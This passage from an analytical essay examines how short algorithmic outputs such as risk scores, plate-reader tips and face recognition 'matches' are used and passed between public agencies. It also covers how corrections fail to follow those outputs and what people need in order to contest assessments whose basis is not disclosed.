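The racial gap in investigations narrowed most among high-risk reports, where it fell by 6 percentage points, or 65 per cent. Two kinds of mistake also became less common. Misses, in which staff did not investigate a report and a child from it entered foster care within six months, fell by 22 per cent for reports involving white children and 11 per cent for those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed none of the allegations fell by 18 per cent for both groups. Among abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score, the share of investigations that confirmed nothing rose over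 the same period, so a general change in families or investigators is unlikely to explain the fall.

Decisions also varied less from one screener to another after the tool was introduced. Before then, several of the 29 screeners whom the researchers could follow had very large racial gaps in the reports they sent for investigation. A default can restrain an unusually biased or careless official where a number open to interpretation might not.

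There are two reasons for caution. The study compares the years before and after August 2016, so it depends on the assumption that Black and white families' chances of investigation would otherwise have changed in parallel. The label also came with a rule, so staff who complied may have been responding to the words "High-Risk", to the default, or to the trouble of getting a supervisor to sign. If the rule caused most of the effect, another authority that receives the same words without the rule should not expect the same results.

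### A randomised trial of a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the strongest evidence in favour of a short output, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about six workers could see a score for some families and not for others. Each family kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the researchers could follow the children in each group. They used statewide hospital records, which neither the workers nor the tool's builders had seen.

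Among the 3,431 children with long enough follow-up, those whose families had a visible score had 29 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, an average of 0.15 per child instead of 0.21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 6 to 51 per cent, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. The share of children whose hospital records put them in the top 1 per cent on an index of harm fell from about 1.6 to 0.5 per cent. Visits for conditions unrelated to maltreatment, such as cancer, did not change, which makes it less likely that the reductions came from parents avoiding hospitals.

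Differences between groups of children shrank too. Without the score, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had higher levels of harm than other children, and with it these gaps were 50 to 80 per cent smaller. None of the four reductions was statistically significant alone, but together they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Teams that could not see the score were also 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams that could see it investigated both groups at similar rates. The county is mostly white and only about 170 Black children took part, so the estimated size of that change is unreliable.

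Rhema Vaithianathan, whose group built the tool, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme that included the trial. Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance. They chose the hospital subsample later, disclosed this, and got similar results with all the children.

#### How the score helped

Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see the score, and seeing it did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. It did change which children they chose from among those with similar scores. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen it and on 6 per cent when it had not. Children whom teams left alone also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

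Grimon and Mills explain this with a model of a worker who has a noisy impression of a child's risk. Let r be the true risk and m the worker's impression, which is r plus a random error ε. The worker's best estimate mixes the impression with the average risk α of children in the same group:

estimate = (1 − γ) × α + γ × m, where γ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(ε)).

The more error there is in the worker's impression, the smaller γ becomes and the more the worker relies on the average. Suppose the average, α, is 20 and the evidence about one child points to 5. If the errors vary as much as the true risks do, γ is 0.5 and the worker's estimate is 12.5. Halving the variance of the errors raises γ to two thirds and lowers the estimate to 10, closer to the 5 that the evidence suggests. The same change reduces the damage from prejudice, because workers who overestimate the average risk in a group rely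 less on that average when they have a clearer impression of the child.

Grimon and Mills searched the notes that teams wrote during meetings for signs of how the score might have made the impression clearer. Teams that could see the score mentioned siblings or custody more often, by about 4 percentage points. They also used more words about time and urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", again by about 4 points. The researchers infer that a ready-made summary of the family's past let workers focus on the current allegation and on who was looking after the children. The benefits were concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, which fits this account.

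The evidence for the mechanism is much weaker than the evidence for the benefit. The changes in the notes are small, and a screen that lists a score for each child would naturally lead people to mention the other children. The researchers also accept that they cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score reminded workers to think about the family's history. If so, an even shorter output might have worked as well.

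#### What the workers could see

These workers had much more information than the score. A team heard the full account of the call read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Team members could consult the family's child protection history, contacts with the criminal courts and notes from past investigations, and they could read nearly everything the tool used. They knew that the tool did not use the current allegation. They had practised on examples chosen to show why they should not decide by score alone, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. They had helped to design the tool and did not have to use it, though they wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where they could see it.

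The screen also displayed the probability that a child would enter foster care, which ranged from under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 to 14 per cent at 15 and 48 per cent at 20. As in Douglas County, workers seem to have used only the score in their discussions. They made good use of this rank from 1 to 20, although the probability next to it was more informative.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, selecting the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, children would probably have fared no better than they did with workers who could see the score. A rule like Allegheny's, requiring an investigation for every score of 20, would have increased the number of investigations by a fifth for little further benefit, because most of the high-scoring children whom workers chose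 not to investigate when they could see the score came to little harm. This seems hard to reconcile with the success of Allegheny's default. The two counties differ in many ways, however, and a default may help most where individual screeners make the first recommendation, because a team that has to agree can already restrain members whose judgments are extreme.

#### Why Douglas County looked different

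The findings from the two Colorado counties conflict less than they appear to, even though the score did much good in one and caseworkers in the other mostly explained it away. In the trial, too, workers did not investigate more often when the score was high, so a researcher who looked only for changed decisions might have concluded that the score had no effect. Most of the improvement that Grimon and Mills measured would not have been visible in a sample of 207 reports.

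The timing of the score may also matter. In Douglas County, teams consulted the score after they had formed a view, so it could only confirm or contradict that view. In the trial, the score came before the main discussion, when it could still influence what people talked about. Neither study varied the order, so this is conjecture, but a county could test it cheaply.

### When a short output is enough

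In the Colorado trial and in Allegheny County, the people who received the score could read most of the records behind it and also had the caller's account, which the score left out. A short output is most likely to help officials in that position, because they can decide without it and need it only to point out something they can look into. The car salesman who read that Sergio Ramirez's name matched one on a government list had nothing to look into, and neither did the leasing agent who read "Record(s) Found".

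The output also matched the decision, since both tools were built for choosing where to send an investigator. When a label is used directly in a detention decision, as in Broward County, a mistake immediately harms the person labeled.

No study here compared officials who received a label with officials who received a fuller message about the same cases and otherwise had the same file. Grimon and Mills compared a score with no score, and Rittenhouse and colleagues compared a label and its default with the years before either existed. The evidence therefore supports adding a short output to a file that officials can already read. It does not show that they would do as well with the output alone, or that reasons and error rates would have added nothing.

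Staff who can read the file can still be misled by errors in it. Allegheny staff could make up for wrong scores because the records were correct and the software had misread them. If an earlier caseworker had entered an allegation against the wrong family, the software would have counted it, and a screener checking the score against the records would have found the same allegation and taken it as confirmation.

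## Labels passed between agencies, and corrections that do not follow them

When an office files an allegation against the wrong family, it misleads everyone who reads its records, but a careful reader can open the file and see who made the entry. An agency that receives only the office's conclusion often has no file to open. Each transfer can remove some of the information about where the conclusion came from, and police in the United States sometimes remove that information on purpose. Each transfer also creates another copy that somebody has to find and change if the conclusion proves wrong.

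### From number plates to a tip

Tau and Burke (2025) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers and picks out those whose journeys look suspicious. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software reads each plate and links it to a place. The Border Patrol combines readings from its own cameras with readings from the Drug Enforcement Administration, local police and private companies. For a time, it could use at least 1,600 plate readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety.

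The readings show where a vehicle usually goes, which the agency calls its "pattern of life". An algorithm flags unusual patterns for an agent to inspect, and the agent may then alert police along the route. A local officer looks for a traffic offence, such as speeding or an air freshener blocking the windscreen, and stops the driver for that. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

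Local officers sometimes get more than a risk label. Tau and Burke obtained more than 70 pages of messages from a WhatsApp group called Northwest Highway, in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies exchanged tips. Many tips were based on little more than a quick trip to the border region and back, but members also shared home addresses and social media profiles, so a deputy could know a good deal about a driver. Nothing in Tau and Burke's account suggests that deputies learned how often such trips involve smuggling, which they would need to know to judge whether a trip was suspicious.

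The people who ran the programme disagree about that. A former agent who had worked on pattern detection in California said it found contraband 85 per cent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. They may have been describing different things, since the official's claim excludes seizures in which agents had combined a tip with other intelligence.

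*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a tool Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ELITE maps people the agency might deport and gives each address a confidence score. An ICE officer testified in Oregon that a raid had followed an ELITE lead and that he did not know what data the tool's recommendations were based on.

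### How a traffic offence hides the tip

The driver usually hears only about the traffic offence. Police call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the offence walls off the tip. The US Supreme Court allows an officer who has seen a real traffic offence to stop the driver to investigate something else. Because the offence is a sufficient legal reason for the stop, a prosecutor can often defend it without mentioning the tip.

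Joel Babb, a Texas deputy, testified that he typically wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledged a tip from another agency but revealed very little about it. Former officials said the Border Patrol even proposed dropping charges when a case risked exposing its hidden cameras.

There is a real argument for keeping tips secret, but secrecy also hides their failures. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, told Texas authorities that releasing records would help people avoid detection, and a smuggler who knew which routes attracted attention would take another. But if a search finds nothing and the paperwork mentions only a lane change, nobody can later use it to count the tip as wrong. Unless the agents keep their own tally, they cannot know the positive predictive value of their label either.

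The stops that become public are an unrepresentative sample. Some come to light because the police found something. In November 2024, Nebraska deputies stopped the filmmaker Seth Ferranti, supposedly for drifting onto the shoulder, and found more than 400 pounds of marijuana. His lawyers brought plate-reader evidence to his trial, according to Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance?* (2026). A driver who goes home with a warning has much less reason to hire a lawyer.

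Police sometimes disclose the tip behind a stop. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Gutierrez Lugo was taking parcels to the border for a small trucking company. Police and court records show that the Border Patrol had requested the stop and said that the truck could contain contraband. When the officer and the agents who joined him found none, the officer arrested Gutierrez Lugo on a new suspicion, money laundering, because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers, who usually paid in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck, but the company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

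### The stop of Alek Schott

Babb described his reports in a lawsuit brought by Alek Schott, a driver he had stopped. Schott sells products to pipeline companies. In March 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, met a colleague there in the morning and went with her to a business meeting. On 16 March, Babb pulled Schott over as he was driving home past San Antonio, for "drifting over that fog line pretty hard", meaning the line that marks the edge of the road.

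Schott's lawyers describe the stop in the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. Babb sat him in the patrol car and asked about his trip, drugs and cash. Schott refused to let him search the truck, so Babb called for a drug dog, explaining that Schott seemed nervous and had given few details. Body camera footage shows the dog's handler gesturing upwards a split second before the dog jumped at the truck. The deputies treated the jump as an alert and searched for nearly 40 minutes. They found nothing, and Schott left more than an hour after the stop began.

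Babb gave Schott reasons for the stop, but not the original one. Federal agents had followed Schott's overnight trip, and Tau and Burke report that deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request. Schott had never heard of the assessment and so could not contest it. He contested the claim about the fog line instead. His correspondence with the sheriff's office is in The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Babb Emails* (2025). An official there watched Babb's body camera footage and replied that she saw no policy violation. In June 2022 Schott complained that the office had not answered his records request for several months.

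He sued in June 2023. His lawyers seem not to have known about the tip at first, and their account of the stop does not mention one. One of them, Christie Hebert, told Tau and Burke that the firm had taken a clear-cut case of an unlawful stop and found "something much larger". The evidence came from testimony and the Northwest Highway messages. Babb had deleted the chat from his phone, but the lawyers recovered part of it.

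The case got that far largely because Schott had a dashboard camera. Without the recording, a court would have had to choose between his word and the deputy's. The county argued in an early motion to dismiss that the footage did show his truck drifting onto the line, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Institute for Justice representing Texas driver in unreasonable search seizure case*.

#### What the jury decided

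On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict rested on evidence that the traffic violation had not happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The second point matters because federal civil rights law makes a county liable only for violations that its own policy or custom caused, not for a deputy's conduct alone.

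The jury did not need to decide whether the plate-reader programme was legal or how often its tips were right, because a stop for an invented offence is unlawful however good the tip behind it. Schott had sued only the county, its sheriff and two deputies, not the Border Patrol. Campaigners nonetheless describe a larger victory. The Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) presents the verdict as a judgment on a scheme built on mass surveillance, and Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) says the county violated the rights of thousands of Americans.

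Schott's lawyers also emphasize that Babb told Schott after the search, "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". They take this to mean that the county's deputies usually find nothing. They may be right, but Babb was reassuring a driver at the roadside, not citing a count. Across Texas in 2022, police found contraband in fewer than half of 379,680 searches during stops.

The role of AI is less clear than some headlines suggest. Reason reports that AI-powered plate readers flagged an abnormal driving pattern. Babb testified more vaguely that federal agents watched travel patterns and had "a lot of toys", and he did not claim to know what had singled Schott out. An algorithm may have flagged the overnight trip, but plate readers alone would be unlikely to reveal that Schott had met a woman at a hotel, so somebody was probably watching him as well.

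Four years and one trial after the stop, published accounts still disagree about which office had assessed him and sent the tip. Tau and Burke name the Border Patrol. Stanley's (2026) article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, names a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies pool intelligence.

#### An officer who showed the driver the data

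Stanley also reports a stop that went differently. In September 2025 an officer pulled over Grace Knowles on her way from New Orleans to Florida, at first for staying too long in the left lane. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, and she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. He relaxed, told her he worked for the FBI and explained that her travel patterns had looked suspicious. He then showed her the map of her journeys on his screen. He said he had thought she was lying because the system had no readings of her car in New Orleans.

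This is one driver's recollection, and nobody has confirmed which agency the man worked for. If it is accurate, the man misread his own data, since a missing reading is poor evidence of a lie unless the cameras catch nearly every car. Knowles could quickly correct him because he had asked her about what bothered him. Babb, by contrast, had a tip from someone else's system and asked Schott about heroin.

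### What a face recognition "match" is

Police also pass on face recognition results, and the word "match" suggests something closer to a fingerprint than what the software produces. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector. Its developers train it so that two photographs of one person give similar vectors and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. To compare a suspect's vector a with a stored vector b, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

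similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. The software computes this for every photograph in a database, known as the gallery, and lists the most similar faces in order. An officer or analyst looks through the list and may pick one. The "match" that goes to a colleague is that person's name.

The similarity score is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person. Software set to return the 20 most similar faces returns 20 even when the suspect is not in the gallery. Suppose the suspect is in the gallery in 50 per cent of searches, and the software ranks him first in 90 per cent of those. The top candidate is then the right man in 45 per cent of all searches (0.5 × 0.9). A producer who tested the software only on people known to be in the gallery would report that the top candidate was right 90 per cent of the time.

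A threshold helps because it lets the software return no candidates. But the number of false candidates still grows with the size of the gallery. If the software wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in a million, a search of ten million photographs produces about ten false candidates on average. Good software with a strict threshold and a clear, front-facing photograph produces far fewer, but cameras in banks and shops often supply worse pictures.

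Comparing the two photographs side by side is a weak check on a candidate. The software has just searched millions of faces for the ones that look most like the suspect, so a wrong candidate will look like him too. Suppose an officer would say "that's him" of 95 per cent of correct top candidates and 80 per cent of incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2, so the officer's agreement raises the probability only from 45 to 49 per cent. Treating that agreement as separate confirmation partly counts the same evidence twice. Evidence that does not depend on the face, such as where the candidate was that day, can change the probability far more.

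Some agencies reportedly treat a match as the end of the inquiry. Laperruque quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee of the House of Representatives, on ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify. According to Thompson, ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer could disregard even a birth certificate.

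### Osorio v. Kilmer

In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had relied on face recognition alone. According to the complaint, the department's policy treats a match only as a lead.

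ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit on 6 November 2026. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

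At this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Nobody has yet proved that Kilmer did no other checking, and he denies wrongdoing. But the ruling establishes that a case like Osorio's can go ahead in this court.

Meredith considered what the detective, Kilmer, had told whoever issued the arrest warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. On the facts alleged, Kilmer was supposed to know from the department's policy that a match was only a lead, but the person who had to approve the arrest was not told enough to apply the same caution.

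Defendants often do not learn about the match either. Laperruque cites a Chicago police training slide that advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." A candidate list can help the defence because it names other people whom the software also found similar to the culprit. If a report gives only the chosen name, the defence has no other names to compare it with.

### Angela Lipps and the partner agency

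The case of Angela Lipps, which Vagle (2026) describes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, adds a second police force to the chain. Face recognition software that searches billions of photographs from the internet had picked her out, and North Dakota prosecutors had charged her with fraud and theft. Officers arrested her on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. She had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. She was held in a Tennessee jail until October and then in one in Fargo until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges.

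What one force told the other is only partly known. The police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on AI tools used by a "partner agency". Vagle attributes this admission to the police of West Fargo, a neighbouring city. But Lipps was in jail in Fargo, and ID Tech reports a lawsuit against the city of Fargo over an arrest linked to face recognition, presumably hers. West Fargo probably ran the search and Fargo relied on it. Either way, one force built a case on an identification it received from the other.

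Neither account gives the wording of the message. The receiving force may have had a list of candidates with scores, or just a name. This matters because the software's maker warned users that trained officers must corroborate a result independently. If the force that held the licence did not pass on that warning, the receiving force might have taken the identification for the product of an investigation. If it did pass the warning on with the name, the receiving force ignored it. Vagle finds it unclear how much checking anyone did before the warrant.

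He also points out, correctly, that the police do not know how the algorithm reached its result. That probably mattered less than the missing check, since finding out where Lipps had been on the dates of the frauds did not require understanding a neural network. By the time the case reached Tennessee, the officers there were dealing with criminal charges from another state, and arresting officers do not normally redo the identification in such cases.

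### Why corrections travel less well than labels

Lipps and Osorio eventually persuaded a prosecutor or a judge that they were the wrong people, but that does not change what other agencies have on file. The Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a list of plate-camera mistakes, including one in DeKalb County, Georgia, where police wrongly pulled over a driver twice because of an error by Flock's cameras. The officers at the first stop presumably discovered the mistake, but police still stopped the driver again.

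An agency passes on a label because the recipient wants to act on it. A correction only gives the recipient earlier work to undo, and the sender has to admit a mistake. So even well-intentioned agencies will forward fewer corrections than labels.

The losses also multiply. Suppose an agency sends a label to three others, each of those sends it to three more, and each of those to another three. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 copies. Now the first agency withdraws the label, and at every link there is an 80 per cent chance that the correction gets through. It reaches 80 per cent of the first group, 64 per cent of the second and 51 per cent of the third. On average, 22 copies are corrected and 17 stay wrong, most of them at agencies that the first agency has never dealt with. This assumes that every agency recorded where it sent the label. An agency that kept no such record, as happened with Toeslagen's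 scores, cannot forward the correction.

### A police report in Jacksonville

An expungement order is about the strongest correction a wrongly arrested person can get, because it requires agencies to destroy the record. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old father, called Nick in the article, whom sheriff's officers in Jacksonville, Florida, wrongly arrested after a faulty use of face recognition. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have disappeared still remained.

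Under Florida law, the court clerk sends the order to the arresting agency, which must forward it to every agency to which it has given the record. The clerk must also notify any agency that the court's own files show as a recipient. The correction should therefore follow the same path as the record, but this depends on the arresting agency, whose mistake the order concerns, to destroy its own papers and remember whom it told. The judge and Nick had the correction, but a reader of the surviving report would see why the police suspected him and have no way of knowing that a court had ordered the report destroyed.

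The report also repeats any mistake the officers made about the match. McConvey (2026) argues in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police there treated candidates as probable cause, the standard of evidence for an arrest, when they should have treated them as leads. Someone who read only the report would take the candidate for a suspect whom police had grounds to arrest.

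### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the London riots of 2011 to track people it linked to gangs. Software gave each person a score for the harm they might cause, and the score became a label of red, amber or green. In October 2017 the database held 3,806 people, nearly two-thirds of them green, according to Amnesty International's 2018 report *Trapped in the Matrix*. Police shared the list with bodies such as councils, housing associations and schools. Amnesty described a family who received a letter threatening eviction unless their son gave up his involvement with gangs, when he had been dead for more than a year.

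Amnesty's concerns prompted the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, to investigate. It accepted that the database had a valid purpose but concluded in November 2018 that the police were breaking data protection law. The police shared the database wholesale with outside bodies, without distinguishing enough between high-risk and low-risk people. The database also failed to distinguish clearly between perpetrators and victims of gang crime, so a housing officer could receive the name of a boy a gang had stabbed and mistake him for a member.

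When police decided that someone was no longer active in a gang, they took the name off the Matrix. The regulator found that some London boroughs then kept informal lists of the people removed, and could go on monitoring them. These boroughs had received the corrections but used them to compile new lists. The regulator ordered the police to erase these lists and gave them six months to make the whole system comply with the law.

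In January 2017 an employee of Newham council emailed the details of 203 people on the Matrix to 44 recipients, without removing personal information that should have been taken out. Later that year rival gang members obtained photographs of the list through Snapchat. Some people on it became victims of violence, though the regulator could not say whether the leak was the cause. It fined the council £145,000 in 2019. If the police had cleared one of the 203 the day after the email, the change would have appeared only in the database, because nobody could recall the copies that had already leaked.

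In November 2022 the police settled a legal challenge by conceding that they had run the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private life, and agreeing to remove more than 1,000 low-risk people from it. In February 2024 they replaced it with a new tool, the Violence Harm Assessment. Closing a database prevents new copies, but it also means that a council with an old printout can no longer check the database to see whether a name is still current.

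### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Corrections can fall behind labels within minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Software that searches the school's camera footage for guns flagged his crumpled crisp packet as a possible weapon. Omnilert, which makes the software, said that its reviewers had looked at the image and sent it to the school district's safety team within seconds.

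The district's staff reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it, according to a letter that the principal, Kate Smith, sent to families. But Smith had also received the alert and did not realise that they had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon. The police department maintained that they had responded proportionately to the information they had.

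The safety team and Omnilert, whose system showed the alert as resolved, knew it was false, but the principal, the school's officer and the precinct did not. Omnilert and the district's superintendent both defended the system, saying it had worked as intended, and up to the cancellation it had. The problem was that the principal could act on the alert without knowing the result of the check.

The district could have sent alerts to the safety team first and to the principal only after confirmation. That would probably have prevented this incident, but it would delay the response when the gun is real, and a few seconds can matter in a school shooting. Alternatively, the district could send every cancellation with the same urgency as the alert, to everyone who had received it. But the precinct had not received the alert, only what the school's officer passed on from the principal, so someone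 would still have had to phone to call the police off.

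## Contesting an assessment whose basis is not disclosed

The police could settle the alert about Taki Allen by searching him, because it concerned one object in one place. A label such as "high risk" can be correct even for someone who turns out to be honest, so a search cannot settle it. To contest the label, the person has to find a mistake in the assessment, but the producer usually holds the information needed to find one.

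### What a successful challenge needs

Computer scientists have mostly studied recourse rather than how to contest a decision. A rejected applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision and asks what to do before applying again, such as paying off a loan. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong and wants the authority to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues offer two definitions of "wrong", both based on the authority's own aims.

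Let y be 1 if a person has the outcome and 0 if not. A decision is normatively correct if the authority acts when y = 1 and does not act when y = 0. It is epistemically correct if the authority acts only when the person's true probability of the outcome, p(x), is above the authority's threshold, τ, and always acts in that case. Suppose the outcome is cheating and the threshold is 0.5. Flagging an honest person whose true probability is 0.7 is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Flagging someone whose true probability is 0.3, because a poor model put it at 0.6, is epistemically incorrect even if that person did cheat.

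The definitions suit the many disputes that never reach a court, because an authority cannot easily reject its own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions do not cover every complaint. A parent who thinks that 0.5 is far too low a threshold for stopping a family's income, or that the model discriminates, is disputing the principles themselves and needs other arguments.

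Three kinds of evidence should, on this account, lead an authority to reverse its decision. A bare label withholds something essential to each.

| Ground for reversal | What the person has to show | What a bare label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting models | Equally good models would have decided differently | Those models' predictions, which only the producer can compute |
| Wrong feature values | A recorded fact is false, and correcting it changes the decision | The recorded facts and a way to rerun the model |
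| Neglected overruling evidence | A fact the model never used would change the decision | The list of inputs, and how strongly the label counts against the person |

Suppose a producer trains 100 models in the same way, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and 70 of them flag a woman while 30 do not. Whatever the right answer is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that, if the recorded facts are correct, the chance that a model drawn from this process is wrong about a person is at least the smaller of the two shares. They want authorities to tell people what those shares are.

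This ground is weaker than it looks, because the 30 per cent describes the process that produced the model, and the authority used only one model. If the woman belongs above the threshold, the model that flagged her was right and the 30 models that placed her below it were wrong. Disagreement on that scale is a good reason for an official to look at her case again, but less clearly a reason to reverse the decision.

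A false record is a much better ground for a challenge. Suppose the woman's file lists six overpayments that belong to someone with the same name. Removing them lowers her score from 0.83 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.8. The authority can hardly reply that the model may be unreliable on the corrected figures, since it relies on the model for everybody else. But she needs to see the record to find the mistake, and she needs the new score to show that the mistake changed her label. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if" access, which would let people run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

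A person can try to overrule a label with evidence from outside the model, such as the drafts and version history that a student accused of cheating might produce. How much evidence she needs depends on how strongly the label predicts the outcome. Suppose the authority acts when the probability of the outcome is above 50 per cent, and two in three flagged people have the outcome, which is odds of 2:1. A flagged woman has a letter from her employer of a kind that is three times as common among flagged people without the outcome as among those with it. The letter lowers the odds to 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent, so the authority should reverse its decision. If nine in ten flagged people had the outcome, the same letter would lower the probability only to 75 per cent, which is still above the threshold. If she doesn't know what proportion of flagged people have the outcome, she cannot tell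 whether one letter is enough.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a theorem that an ideal model with more evidence makes no more wrong decisions, on average, than one with less. This holds for the number of wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but can fail at other thresholds. If 100 people each have a risk of 0.15 and the threshold is 0.2, the authority acts on none of them and makes 15 mistakes, all misses. Suppose new evidence then puts half of them at 0.25 and half at 0.05. The authority acts on the first half and makes 40 mistakes, 37.5 of them false alarms. If mistakes are weighted by how bad they are, with a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, as this threshold implies, the total falls from 60 to 47.5. New evidence is therefore still worth hearing, but it may lead an authority with a low threshold to wrongly act on more people.

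### Explanations that reveal an error somewhere

Producers can use software to explain a result, and many scholars expected such explanations to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three common methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the facts that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the person's, to estimate which facts raise or lower the score. Anchors are short sets of conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision in similar cases.

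Suppose a lender refuses a woman with an income of €30,000, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with €30,100. She may rightly think that she and an applicant with €30,100 deserve the same answer. One of the two decisions is then wrong, but it could be the acceptance of the imaginary applicant. Some small differences also justify different decisions, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old but accepts an 18-year-old, who can legally borrow.

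LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raised her chance of approval, which makes little sense. If the simple formula imitates the model well enough, the model's probabilities are wrong for somebody in a similar position. Her own probability could still be right, or wrong by too little to change the decision. An anchor can conflict in the same way with a fact she considers sufficient reason for approval, such as a very high salary.

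Even when the person's intuition is correct, these conflicts prove only that the model has an error somewhere near their case. Nearly every model has such errors, so finding one justifies further questions but not a reversal. The proofs cover only these three methods, though Freiesleben and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for others.

### What affected people want to know

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Amsterdam had designed a model to estimate how likely a reported home was to be an illegal holiday let, so that inspectors could choose which reports to pursue. By January 2024, the city had not put the model into service. Each participant read an invented letter from their own city, which accused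 them of letting their home illegally and mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and then an information sheet about the model.

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them. The sheet listed the features that had raised the score, headed by "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5", but this did not satisfy them. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant complained, asking instead what rule he or she had broken. The weights were little help in preparing a challenge, because an owner cannot dispute a correct street code or question an anonymous neighbour.

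Participants' interest in the model depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly did not want to learn how it worked. Those who knew more asked about the data, and only those with experience of AI fairness wanted to examine how the city had developed the model. Some began to question the system when they imagined that they had never let their home, because they would then have to prove that they hadn't. Many wanted an independent third party to help them. Participants generally thought a challenge would work better if people brought it as a group, and some pointed out that they could then compare cases and notice repeated errors.

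The participants were reacting to an imagined accusation. The letter also stated that the city "has found" the home to be illegally rented, which no risk score could establish. People accused of an offence naturally ask for the evidence. If the letter had only said that an inspector would visit because of a report, the participants might have been content with less evidence.

### When one body scores and another decides

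A person who asks for the reasons behind an assessment may find that nobody has to give them. A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that predicts whether people will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

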